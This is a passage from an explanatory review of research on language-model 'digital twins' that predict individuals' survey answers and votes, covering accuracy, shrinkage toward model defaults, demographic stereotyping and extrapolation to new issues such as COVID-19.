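Macro F1 is the average of this number for "agree" and for "disagree". It penalises a model for always choosing the more common answer. If 60% of stances were "agree", a model that always predicted "agree" would be 60% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 37.5%, because it would never find a disagreement. Flipping a coin would give a macro F1 of about 50%.

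The nine models' average macro F1 was 50.5% with no information about the person, 56.0% with demographic facts, 56.5% with earlier stances and 57.8% with both. (These figures are from the paper's results table. The gains stated in its text are slightly larger.) Earlier stances helped about as much as demographic facts, and neither helped much. The best model, Phi-4, reached 63.5% with both.

The models and data partly explain these modest scores. The models had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably do better. The data included an average of only 16 earlier stances per user, and many users had far fewer. Some stances were on topics that reveal little about a person's politics, such as whether bishops are more valuable than knights in chess.

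The results also varied by topic. On politics, religion and society, demographic facts improved predictions substantially, and replacing them with earlier stances added little. On sport, entertainment, cars and travel, earlier stances were more useful. Malone and colleagues suggest that political and religious beliefs are more closely tied to social identity, while tastes in sport or travel depend more on personal experience. If so, a model could predict many of Maya's political views fairly well from demographic facts alone, and be wrong mainly where she differs from people who share her demographics.

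An example in the paper shows how a model can overstate the evidence about a person's views. The user describes himself as agnostic, disagrees that humans are "the main focus of God" and thinks that people should rely more on logic than on faith. The model predicts that he would not agree that one needs a God to explain the creation of the universe, and cites his "established atheism". The prediction is reasonable, but the record does not establish that he is an atheist.

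### What a long interview adds

Park and colleagues had much richer records and a much stronger model. The table gives exact-match accuracy on the 150 GSS questions they scored, first for people's original survey answers and then for their answers two weeks later.

| Information used for the prediction | Original answers | Answers two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | – |
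| Short self-description | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 70.7% |
| The person's own original answer | – | 79.5% |

Predictions based on a participant's age, gender, race, party and ideology were hardly more accurate than choosing the most common answer for everyone. The most common answers come from the sample itself, so a representative wouldn't have them in practice. An interview raised accuracy nine percentage points above the demographic prediction, and the interview and survey answers together raised it twelve. The researchers had committed in advance to comparing interviews with demographic facts, but they added the survey-based records later. Three of them have since founded a company that develops such simulations, although they designed the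 study and collected the data before that.

The last column is closer to how a representative would work, because people give their record on one day and face a new question on another. Accuracy falls by two points for the fullest record, but by only a tenth of a point for demographic facts. A likely reason is that the answers in the record and the original answers to the hidden questions came from the same survey session. Both would then reflect whatever was on the person's mind that day, as Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts. The best of these predictions is almost nine points less accurate against the later answers than the person's own original answer is.

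A fraction of the two-hour interview provides most of its benefit. In an exploratory test, accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers deleted a random 80% of the transcript. Participants' short descriptions of their own background and personality produced predictions no better than demographic facts did.

The model also predicted some groups better than others. When people were grouped by politics, on a seven-step scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, the gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups was 7.9 points if the model had only demographic facts. With interviews and survey answers, the gap was 5.2 points, about the same as the gap in how consistently these groups repeated their own answers. The gaps by education and income also shrank, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

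Decision trees, a standard, older statistical method, were 72.6% accurate when trained on the survey answers of about 840 other participants, including their answers to the question being predicted. This was practically the same accuracy as the language model given the interview and survey answers. Trained on only 200 other people's answers, the decision trees were still 69.8% accurate, about the same as the language model given only the interview. If 200 residents of Maya's town completed a long survey that included the ambulance question, and Maya completed the rest of it, the town might predict her vote about as well without a language model or an interview. A language model fine-tuned on other participants' interviews and answers did better, at 75.2%, but fine-tuning requires the same kind of survey.

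### Does it matter how the record is organised?

A two-hour interview or 400 survey answers make a long prompt, so several researchers have tested whether a summary is enough. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey that asked each person more than 900 questions in 2023. They withheld the answers to 183 questions and tested three models, varying how much information the models received and in what form.

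Given the full record, every model predicted answers more accurately from a plain list of past questions and answers than from a written portrait of the person. Adding more questions to the record kept improving the predictions, but the last quarter of them helped little. The best accuracy was 78.8%, but this uses a more generous score that credits near misses, so it is not a better result than Park and colleagues' 72.8%. The highest correlation across people was 0.59. Having the models reason explicitly before answering improved the correlation but not the accuracy. Similarly, the predictions 3 and 5 separated Maya from Tom but were no closer to their answers.

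Ye and colleagues found that reorganising a person's record can improve predictions. They had a model sort each Twin-2K-500 transcript into three profiles, covering the person's background, how they make decisions and what they value. In a test on 100 people, using these profiles instead of the raw transcript raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points with one small model and 1.19 with another. Letting the model that wrote the profiles make bolder inferences about the person produced no detectable further gain.

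The improvement was largely in the pricing study, which is only one of the 17 tasks but supplies a third of the scored items. When the researchers weighted every task equally, the gain remained statistically significant for only one of the two models. Most of the benefit came from the profile of what the person values, which includes their budget and earlier answers about what they would pay for things. The pricing questions are about much the same thing, so the profile seems to have helped by making relevant answers easier to find. It would help less in predicting Maya's views, because her record has no answers about anything like driverless ambulances.

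The findings on summaries are therefore mixed, but the differences are small, and the record's content matters much more than its format. Park and colleagues lost only 0.7 points when they replaced interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which suggests that the model relied more on what people said than on how they said it.

Even a complete and well-organised record may contain little information about some behaviour. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, Toubia and colleagues reached an accuracy of about 0.72 on Twin-2K-500, or 0.88 after dividing by test-retest agreement. Many of the hidden questions come from experiments on framing, anchoring and similar effects, where the wording of a problem or an irrelevant number changes people's answers. Ye and colleagues warned the model that wrote their profiles that susceptibility to most of these biases is hard to predict from cognitive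 ability. A low score on such a task may therefore reflect missing information rather than a misreading of the record.

### When the interview does not contain the answer

In their interviews, participants had neither stated nor implied their answers to about six in ten GSS questions. Park and colleagues found that, on these questions, predictions from the interviews were still 5 percentage points more accurate than predictions from demographic facts. This is the study's closest measure of extrapolation, so it is the most relevant to Maya's ambulance vote.

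It also implies that interviews help much more when they contain the answer. The overall advantage over demographic facts is nine points. If that also holds for the 200 participants whose transcripts the researchers checked, the advantage must be about 15 points on questions whose answers people had stated or implied, three times as large as on the rest. A representative's good average may therefore come mainly from questions where it hardly has to extrapolate.

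An earlier analysis of 59 participants gave a similar result. The researchers removed GSS questions from the scoring one by one, starting with those the interviews were most likely to answer directly. The interviews' advantage over demographic facts shrank but didn't disappear. With 80 questions removed, normalised accuracy was 0.79 for predictions based on interviews and 0.71 for those based on demographic facts.

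It isn't clear where the remaining advantage comes from. The transcripts may contain many clues that are each too weak to count as implying an answer, or the model that checked them may have missed some passages. The demographic record in this study also contained only five facts, whereas the interviewer asked about education, income, religion, marriage and work as well. Some of the 5 points could therefore come from knowing more of the person's social categories rather than from understanding their particular outlook. A fair test would compare the interview with a demographic record that included all of these facts.

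The economic games required a larger inference, from what people say about themselves to what they do with money. In one game, participants received $5 and decided how much to give to another participant. In others, they chose whether to trust or cooperate with someone. No participant had told the interviewer how they would play, and the model that checked the transcripts found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases.

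Here, predictions from interviews and survey answers were no more accurate than predictions from demographic facts. With choices converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the former were off by 0.29 on average and the latter by 0.27. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21, so there was some room for improvement, but not much.

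The richer records did help slightly with telling people apart. Within each game, predicted and actual choices correlated across people at 0.11 when the model had interviews and survey answers, and at 0.04 when it had demographic facts. People's own choices on the two occasions correlated at 0.44. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Maya could talk at length about the importance of helping strangers, and the model would still be poor at predicting how much of the $5 she would give away.

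## What do models fall back on when the record is silent?

The interviews contained almost nothing about how participants would play the economic games, but Claude Opus 5.5 still had to name an amount. In one game, a player decides how much money to send to a partner, who receives three times that sum and may return some of it. The real participants sent 68% of their money on average. When Park and colleagues gave the model an empty record, it sent 50%, which is what it would have answered for anyone. When they gave it each participant's full interview and survey answers, which ran to thousands of words, it sent 52% on average.

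Most of those predictions came from the model default. Other predictions come from something the person said, an inference, or demographic facts. A vote on Maya's behalf could come from any of these, and the ballot would look the same in each case.

### Four sources of a predicted answer

The safest source is *retrieval*, in which the model finds the answer in the record. If someone discussing their health says they are too ill to work, the model can use that remark to answer a later question about employment. Maya's record would allow retrieval if the town asked whether she supports public health care, but it contains nothing about driverless ambulances. The danger is that the model may mistake a near match, such as an old remark in favour of driverless buses, for an answer.

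*Inference* combines what the person said with the model's knowledge of which views tend to go together. One participant in the study by Park and colleagues said that nobody should impose their principles on others, and the model that labelled the transcripts treated this as a basis for the participant's view on prayer in schools. Maya's views on health care, taxes and technology firms support conflicting inferences.

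The *demographic prediction* uses only facts such as Maya's age, sex and former occupation. If the model's training text mostly portrays older people as wary of driverless vehicles, the prediction will be "no". It would be the same for a neighbour of Maya's age who was also a nurse but buys every new gadget.

The last fallback is the *model default*, the answer the model gives when it isn't representing anyone. On the ambulances, that answer may well be yes, because some of the evidence below suggests that language models lean towards technology.

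Suppose Maya's representative votes no. The reason could be her distrust of technology firms, which she has expressed, or her age, which she would not recognise as a reason. A tester can check by asking the same question three times: with her full record, with only her demographic facts, and with no information about her. If all three answers are no, the tester can't tell which source mattered. If the answer with no information is yes and the other two are no, the demographic facts were enough to produce the vote, and the rest of her record made no visible difference. The test shows that the model used something particular to Maya only if the full-record answer differs from both of the others, though the model may still have used that information badly.

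Separating retrieval from inference is harder. In their earlier analysis of 59 participants, Park and colleagues removed the 30 survey questions most open to retrieval and then the 30 most open to inference. The second step reduced the interviews' lead over demographic facts only from 0.095 to 0.080 in normalised accuracy. But the labelling model had assessed one interview answer at a time, so it would have missed inferences that combine two or three remarks, as many good inferences about a person do.

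### Shrinkage

Suppose the town asks about the ambulances on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). With an empty record the model answers 5. Maya's record, taken entirely by itself, points to 2. One can describe the prediction as a weighted average of these two numbers:

*âᵢ*(*q*) = *w* × *eᵢ* + (1 − *w*) × *M*(∅, *q*)

Here *eᵢ* is the answer that the record points to, and *w* is its weight, between 0 and 1. If *w* is 0.3, the prediction is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1, which is slightly on the side of support even though Maya's record points clearly to opposition.

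Statisticians call this pull *shrinkage*. They call the starting point, which is what one would predict before learning anything about the person, a *prior*. A language model does not literally calculate this average, but its answers often behave as if it did.

Shrinkage also makes the predictions for different people more alike. If Tom's record points to 6, his prediction is 5.3. The two records are four points apart, but the predictions are only 1.2 points apart, although Tom is still predicted to be the keener of the two. A model can therefore rank people correctly while placing nearly all of them too close to its default.

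Some shrinkage is desirable, because a record is imperfect evidence. Let *s* be the standard deviation of people's views around the average, a measure of how widely they differ, and let *t* be the typical size of the error one would make by relying on the record alone. Under standard assumptions, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

If both are 1.5 points, the record should get a weight of 0.5. If the record bears so little on the question that *t* is 3 points, its weight should fall to 0.2. A cautious statistician with no information on Maya's view of ambulances would also predict a value close to the average.

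But the statistician would use the average view of a group Maya belongs to, such as the residents of her town, while a model's default doesn't come from polling any group. Suppose the residents' average is 3.5. With the same record and the same weight of 0.3, the prediction would be 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 3.5 = 3.05, which is against the scheme. Starting from the model's default of 5 gave 4.1, which is in favour.

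### Digital twins in nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how far a record moves a model from its default. The researchers recruited 1,784 members of the Twin-2K-500 panel for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, online privacy and luxury goods. Many took part in more than one study. The researchers registered their 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not choose the most striking ones afterwards. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers to over 500 questions and had it answer the new questions as that person.

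They compared these twins with the same model given only 14 demographic facts, the same model given nothing about the person, and random answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

This accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses, which is why random answers do so well. Predictions from the full record, which includes hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and money, were not significantly more accurate than predictions from the demographic facts alone. Those answers did help the model rank people, although a correlation of 0.197 is low. When the record is empty, the correlation is still above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers also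 differed between versions.

Correlation can improve much more than accuracy. For predictions of how far people felt a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The model became better at ranking people by how little control they felt, but hardly better at predicting each person's answer.

Peng and colleagues also measured the average distance between sets of answers, after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1. The twins' answers were 0.132 from the demographic predictions, 0.175 from the model default and 0.252 from the answers of the people they represented. Peng and colleagues concluded that the twins' answers were too close to those of the underlying model and, where they differed, were based heavily on demographic stereotypes.

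These distances look worse than they are, because people's own answers are noisy. Suppose Maya has a 70% chance of saying yes, and most people with her demographic facts also lean towards yes. The best possible prediction for her is then always yes, and so is the demographic prediction, but Maya's actual answer is yes only 70% of the time. A twin can therefore be closer to the stereotype than to the person even when its predictions are the best possible.

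The same goes for their finding that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Best guesses should vary less than the answers they predict. In Park and colleagues' study, decision trees trained directly on other participants' answers produced predictions with only 85% of the participants' spread.

The near tie in accuracy between the full record and the demographic facts is harder to explain away. The model may have failed to use the record, or the record may have contained little to use. To find out, Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical method, XGBoost, on other participants' answers to the new questions. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with the full records and 650 people's answers to train on. The records apparently contained little information about these outcomes, at least in a form XGBoost could find, and much of the shrinkage was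 therefore justified. The twins, which were given no answers to the new questions, ranked people about as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 participants, but their accuracy only matched that of XGBoost trained on about 75.

### Where the default leans

If records move predictions only a little, their starting point matters a great deal. The twins' mean answer to a question differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, and many of the differences followed a pattern. The twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they represented, and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. They also trusted other people more, supported regulating hidden fees more strongly, and were more willing to pay taxes to improve health care for everyone. When they rated the creativity of ideas, they marked ideas down for coming from a human.

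Maya's two main reasons to vote against the ambulances are her distrust of technology firms and her opposition to new taxes. If these leanings carry over to a new issue, they would push her representative towards a yes vote on both counts.

The twins were also too rational and too well informed. They correctly answered factual questions that real participants got wrong, and more often chose the answer that a person with strong quantitative skills would choose. They strongly reproduced people's tendency to keep a preselected option in a classic experiment, but failed to reproduce it in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the published result. If so, its answers in the classic experiment came from research on people in general and drew little on the participants' records.

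Peng and colleagues did not establish where the leanings come from. They suggest the training text, the later training in which people rate a model's answers, or the instructions a company adds to every conversation. For a representative, the direction of the leanings matters more than their cause. Random errors in a thousand residents' votes would largely cancel out, but a shared lean towards technology would add up and could lead to the approval of a scheme that most residents oppose.

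Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Some of this gap might remain even with a perfect model, because Park and colleagues found that the groups their model predicted least accurately, such as people who had not finished high school, also changed their own answers most over two weeks.

### A study with the opposite result

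In the current revision of their study, Park and colleagues repeated several of these comparisons with Claude Opus 5.5. To measure the model's default answers, they asked it the General Social Survey questions 200 times without any information about a person. On 83% of the questions, all 200 runs gave the same answer. They then checked whether the model's predictions for 200 participants matched the default answers more often than the participants' own answers.

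Predictions from demographic facts agreed with the generic answer 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time, the same pattern that Peng and colleagues had described. With the interview and survey answers together, predictions agreed with the person more often (73%) than with the generic answer (64%). With interviews alone or survey answers alone, predictions were also closer to the person than to the generic answer, but by smaller margins.

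When this model had the fullest record and its prediction differed from the generic answer, the prediction matched what the person had said 67% of the time. The generic answer would have been right in at most 25% of those cases.

Models' predictions were harder to move away from the demographic prediction. With interviews and survey answers combined, they agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the demographic prediction 69% of the time, a small difference (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.1 points). With only one of the two kinds of record, they agreed slightly more often with the demographic prediction (72%) than with the person (69%). Predictions from participants' short descriptions of themselves did far worse, agreeing with the demographic prediction 75% of the time and with the person 60%.

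The researchers also looked at only the answers that participants repeated two weeks later, which removes much of the noise. On those answers, the advantage of the combined record over the demographic prediction grew to 7.6 points, and even predictions from interviews alone were slightly closer to the person. So unstable answers caused some of the apparent stereotyping.

Some of the leanings remained. On questions about whether people are fair, helpful and trustworthy, predictions from the combined record were still somewhat more favourable than the participants were, though predictions from interviews alone were less favourable. The researchers found almost no partisan lean and no excess confidence in science. They did not test attitudes to hiring algorithms or targeted advertising, where Peng and colleagues had found the lean towards technology, so that result still stands for a question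 like Maya's.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than GPT-4.1, but a better model may not be the explanation. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's data, and Centaur, a model trained to predict behaviour in psychology experiments, and none did clearly better than GPT-4.1. The highest correlation they obtained was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off.

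Park and colleagues first ran their study with GPT-4o, so they can compare two models on the same people. Replacing it with Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by about four points, averaged over the five kinds of record. But the gain for the combined record was only 0.2 points larger than the gain for demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The newer model predicted answers better overall, but it was not noticeably better at using what was particular to each person. This makes it unlikely that the choice of model explains most of the disagreement. Running Opus 5.5 on the 19 studies would test this more directly, and Peng and colleagues have published the data for it.

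How much the predictions vary depends partly on the model. When the models had only demographic facts, GPT-4o's answers had 94% of the participants' spread and Opus 5.5's had 70%. GPT-4o was less accurate, so its extra variety was partly noise. A tester who judged a representative by how varied its answers were would have chosen the less accurate model.

The difference could also lie in the kind of record. Park and colleagues got practically the same accuracy from survey answers alone as from two-hour interviews alone, so a record can be useful without an interview. The records' subject matter seems more important. Most of the questions in Twin-2K-500 are about personality, reasoning or money. Park and colleagues' survey records consisted mainly of opinions and facts about the person's life, and the hidden questions covered more of the same.

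This points to the third explanation, the distance between the record and the question, which has the strongest evidence. Decision trees trained on other people's answers did far better with Park and colleagues' survey records than a method that always chose the most common answer. A comparable method gained very little from the records that Peng and colleagues used. Neither result depends on a language model, so the two sets of records must have differed in how much they revealed about the questions.

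The economic games support the same conclusion within a single study. They used the same people, model and records as the survey questions, but they were much further from anything in the records, and the records lost their advantage over demographic facts. The model's choices in the trust game stayed near its default. Its contributions to a shared fund did too, averaging 56% with the full records, compared with a default of 50% and a human average of 74%.

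A third game, the prisoner's dilemma, complicates this. Each player chooses whether to cooperate with a partner, and by default the model cooperated every time. With the combined record, it cooperated 70% of the time, close to the participants' 64%. The records made the group's predicted behavior more realistic, but across the games the predictions were still a poor guide to what each participant would do.

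Two further differences made the task easier for Park and colleagues. Their demographic record had only five facts, while the other had 14, including income, education and religion, so it was easier for their full record to improve on the demographic one. Their questions also came from a survey that researchers have run and written about for half a century. A model may have learned from that literature how answers to those questions go together, but it could not have done so for the many new questions in the 19 studies.

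Maya's case falls between the two studies. Her record contains political opinions, and in the survey such opinions helped predict other political opinions. But driverless ambulances are a new subject for her, and nobody has years of data on how views of them relate to views of technology firms.

### How a low average error can mislead

A default can also look accurate when it happens to suit most of the people in a test. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) used the Facebook posts of 125 people as the records. Four models answered a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person, and the researchers converted the answers into scores from 1 to 5 on five traits. They then repeated the test without the posts.

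For openness, which covers curiosity and interest in art and ideas, GPT-4's predictions were off by an average of 0.50 points when it had the posts. Drawing scores at random from those of a large population gave an error of 0.68, so GPT-4 seems to have learned something about these people. But two small models, Gemma and Llama, had an error of only 0.47 when they had no posts at all. (Random draws are also easy to beat, because each draw adds an error of its own. Always predicting the population average is usually a harder standard.)

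The average error also hides large differences between people. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of participants with the highest openness, 0.4 for the middle half, and about 1.1 for the lowest quarter, which is worse than the random draws did overall. The median participant scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that assumes most people are very open will do well on this sample. It will be wrong about people who don't fit that assumption, and they most need a representative that uses their record.

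Posts helped in some cases. With all 60 items in a single prompt, including posts cut Llama's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68. But the gains were inconsistent, and adding more text from the same person did not reliably improve predictions.

Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's actual trait scores instead of posts. This required hardly any extrapolation, since the model only had to turn a known score into matching answers. GPT-4 did this convincingly for extraversion and neuroticism, and less evenly for the other three traits. The three smaller models often gave near-average answers for people at either end of the scale. Shrinkage can therefore happen even when the record contains what the model needs.

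This was a small study with old models, and Facebook posts provide less information about a person than a two-hour interview, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate a current model would be. The method is still worth copying because it would show whether a model represents only typical people well. Before letting a model vote for residents, a town could check its accuracy separately for those whose known views are unusual.

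### When more detail makes people more alike

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that adding facts to descriptions of invented people made a model's simulations of them less distinct. They began with descriptions that gave only an age and a gender, then added education, a style of making decisions, and a background. While the model answered questions of taste and opinion as each invented person, the researchers recorded its internal states, the long lists of numbers it uses to process text. They then averaged these states and measured how far apart the averages were.

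In a 72-billion-parameter version of the Qwen model, the mean distance between people fell from 14.38 with the simplest descriptions to 5.90 with the richest. Rewording the descriptions made little difference, and lengthening them without adding attributes did not steadily reduce the distance. The fall was larger in models that had gone through instruction tuning, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant. For Qwen, it was about 59% after this training and 35% before. This suggests that instruction tuning also strengthens models' tendency to answer in a common way.

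The researchers also used simulated people to predict whether companies' social media posts would attract high or low engagement, since distances between internal states don't show that the answers are less accurate. Groups described only by age and gender were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles written by a language model and 50.7%, about chance, for profiles defined by experts.

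In another test, Bhattacharyya and colleagues looked at pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly in real data, and asked whether the model's versions of those groups disagreed too. The correlation between real and simulated disagreement was weak or negative. This result is less secure than it looks because leaving out pairs with similar views tends to weaken a correlation. Some of the groups also combined four attributes and may have had few members, so part of their apparent disagreement could be due to chance.

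These people were all invented, which limits how far the findings apply to digital twins. A model has to fill in an invented "decision style" with a stereotype, whereas a real record contains things the person said, some of which bear directly on the question. Real records can make simulated people more distinct. In the study by Park and colleagues, moving from demographic facts to the combined record raised the spread of the predictions from 70% to 87% of the participants' own spread and made the predictions much more accurate.

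But Park and colleagues also report a result that resembles the collapse among invented people. When the model was given participants' short self-descriptions, the spread of its answers fell to 56% and accuracy was no better, even though the descriptions covered background and personality as well as demographics. People who introduce themselves in a paragraph may well mention the same few things, such as family, work and being friendly. If Maya's record were such a paragraph, her representative might have only the description of a kind, hard-working retired nurse to work from.

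Longer records have a different weakness, because the model makes people too consistent. Among the participants, the average absolute correlation between a political or social attitude and the person's ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 in predictions from demographic facts and still 0.38 in predictions from the combined record. The model seems to infer a person's political camp and then give them more of that camp's opinions than they hold. Any good predictor does this to some degree, because it leaves out the accidents that make real people inconsistent. Decision trees also exaggerated the links between survey answers, making them 1.45 times as strong as among participants, compared with 1.74 times for Opus 5.5 with the combined record.

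This hurts people like Maya, who supports public health care and opposes most new taxes, a combination that fits neither the left nor the right well. A model that places her on either side may discount whichever of these views doesn't fit. It would then be predicting her view on ambulances from other people's views, while setting aside one of the few relevant things she did say.

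## How can an extrapolation be tested on a new issue?

Suppose a model correctly predicts 73% of the survey answers that a tester withheld from it. Maya's town wants to know how often the model would be right about driverless ambulances, and its accuracy on that issue may be different.

By the time an issue appears in a survey, newspapers have usually covered it, politicians have taken sides, and language models have been trained on text about it. *How Accurate are GPT-3's Hypotheses About Social Science Phenomena?* (2023) shows how much a model can learn this way. The researchers surveyed 600 Americans about their political attitudes and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, predict whether people who held one attitude would be more or less likely to hold another. It was right 78% of the time without examples, and 94% with five examples and a more elaborate prompt. Ma and Powell's *Can Large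 Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* found that the later GPT-4o could reproduce correlations between people's attitudes on quite different topics.

Such help isn't available for a new issue, which may be why Peng and colleagues' digital twins reproduced a published effect but not a new version of it.

An issue can also become political later. Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) note in *In Silico Sociology* that the first American surveys about COVID-19 found little difference between the parties, but by March 2020 Democrats and Republicans were far apart on what the government should do. *Dynamics of Affective Polarization in Online Social Networks and Large-Language Models* lists masks and vaccination among the issues people once considered apolitical. If one party campaigned for driverless ambulances next year and the other against them, many residents would change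 their answers for a reason that no record made today could contain.

### The transfer assumption

A model's score on old questions can be used to judge its predictions on a new one only if the relation between a person's record and their answer is the same for both. Let *f*(*r*, *x*) be the probability that someone with record *r* says yes to a question with features *x*, such as costing public money or replacing workers with machines. The score measures how well the model approximates *f* on the old questions. It applies to the new question only if *f* also describes answers to that question and the model approximates *f* equally well for the combinations of *r* and *x* involved.

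An extrapolation can be wrong even when the earlier statements behind it are accurate. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that American liberals had a long history of distrusting vaccines as unnatural products of profit-driven drug companies. A model that had learned this from older debates might have wrongly predicted that liberals would refuse the COVID-19 vaccine.

How often the assumption fails depends partly on where political opinions come from. Some political scientists think that people apply a few core values, such as freedom or protection from harm, to each new issue. If so, a record that reveals Maya's values should still help predict her views. Others think that party leaders put together packages of positions for strategic reasons and that their supporters adopt them. In that case, loyal supporters' answers would be hard to predict until the leaders had taken a position.

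### What a model from 2019 predicted about COVID-19

Kozlowski and colleagues tested extrapolation to a new issue with the original GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, shortly before the pandemic. Each prompt first identified the speaker as either a strong conservative and Trump voter or a strong liberal and Clinton voter. It then introduced COVID-19 as one of the biggest current political issues and mentioned a controversy, such as whether masks should be compulsory. It ended with an unfinished sentence like "I believe this is a", which GPT-3 might complete with "terrible idea" or "great plan".

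The researchers covered 49 issues in 179 wordings. They ran each wording 500 times for liberals and 500 times for conservatives, which produced 179,000 completions. A program then scored how close each completion was in meaning to "good idea" or "bad idea", or to a similar pair of opposites. A forecast counted as correct if the gap between liberals and conservatives went in the same direction as in 2020 surveys, regardless of its size.

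The researchers had first tried the method on 37 questions about established issues, such as abortion and gun control. For 35 of these, most wordings gave the right direction. On COVID-19, the paper's abstract reports a match in 84% of cases, significantly better than chance. It doesn't define a case, and the figure would fit either 41 of the 49 issues or about 150 of the 179 wordings. Either way, 84% is the share of forecasts that put the two political camps in the right order, not the share of people whose opinions GPT-3 predicted correctly.

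GPT-3's simulated liberals were more willing than its simulated conservatives to wear masks and get vaccinated, and more supportive of mask mandates and closing businesses. This would not have been obvious in 2019, because psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and aversion to contamination. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and conservatives had been more willing to give up personal liberties for safety after the September 11 attacks. GPT-3's success is therefore evidence that existing political ideas partly determined how Americans would divide over the pandemic.

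This result is weaker evidence than 49 separate successes would be, because the issues all came from one event and most of them followed one pattern. Anyone who guessed that liberals would prefer the stricter measure would have been right about nearly all the questions on masks and vaccines. A simple rule like that, chosen before the pandemic, would be a harder baseline to beat than chance. Kozlowski and colleagues confirmed the result with statistical models that allow for related questions, but such models can't make up for having data from only one pandemic.

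The researchers also wrote the questions with hindsight. In October 2019 nobody would have known to ask about masks in schools. The researchers also told GPT-3 in the prompts that the issues were controversial, which the earliest surveys had not yet shown. A town trying to anticipate opinion would not have this information.

GPT-3 wrongly predicted that conservatives would be more in favour than liberals of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in bars, and more likely to call the virus dangerous. When the researchers had it give reasons, the conservatives it simulated often described the virus as a foreign threat or a biological weapon, while some of the simulated liberals trusted the government and scientists to deal with it. Those are recognisable conservative and liberal ideas, but they led to the wrong answer. A prediction of Maya's vote on the ambulances could go wrong in the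 same way.

A current model could not repeat this test because its training text covers the pandemic. Kozlowski and colleagues propose training models on text in chronological order and saving a copy at each stage. Researchers could then test each copy on events that happened after its training text ends. This would be expensive, partly because much text on the web has the wrong date or none. A few such models may become available anyway. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites one called talkie, described as a "vintage language model from 1930".

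### From two parties to one person

Predicting the direction of a party gap may not help at all in predicting individuals' answers. Suppose a town has equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and 70% of the liberals but only 50% of the conservatives support a mask mandate. A model that predicts more support among liberals has the direction right. But if it predicts each resident's answer from their politics, it can be right about at most 70% of the liberals and 50% of the conservatives, or 60% overall, which is no better than predicting yes for everyone.

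Kozlowski and colleagues simulated only strong partisans, so their study could not show whether GPT-3 would have predicted where individuals departed from the party line. Maya fits neither of their speakers. To test predictions about individuals, researchers would need people who had answered a broad survey in 2019 and then questions about COVID-19 in 2020. They could give a model from 2019 each person's earlier answers and check whether its predictions were more accurate than a rule that assigned everyone their party's position.

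Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) made a similar comparison in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, although not on a new issue. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals, using 67 proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned models on the choices of half the volunteers and predicted those of the other half from demographic facts, including political orientation. The best model was right 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models also tended to do better than assuming that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always choose Bolsonaro's.

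This shows that a model can predict an individual's views better than the party line does. But the model had learned from other Brazilians' choices among the same 67 proposals, so the test only required it to predict the views of new people. Maya's town needs to predict the views of people it already has data on about a new issue.

### New products in a familiar task

The experiment in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* tested predictions on both new people and new questions. Fifty members of the Twin-2K-500 panel had said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price. A program used the answers of 20 members about 20 of the products to search for the parts of a person's record that helped predict purchases. It selected seven earlier answers, four about how freely the person spends money and three about whether they prefer distinctive brands, and wrote a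 rule for using them.

The researchers then fixed the rule and tested it on the other 30 people and the other 20 products. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicted 62.3% of their answers correctly when given the seven answers and the rule, compared with 57.3% when given the full survey transcript. Participants answered the same questions again in a later survey, and the model's predictions matched 62.6% and 55.8% of those answers, respectively. The participants' two sets of answers agreed 85% of the time. The rule therefore helped with people and products that the researchers hadn't used to develop it, but the predictions were still poor.

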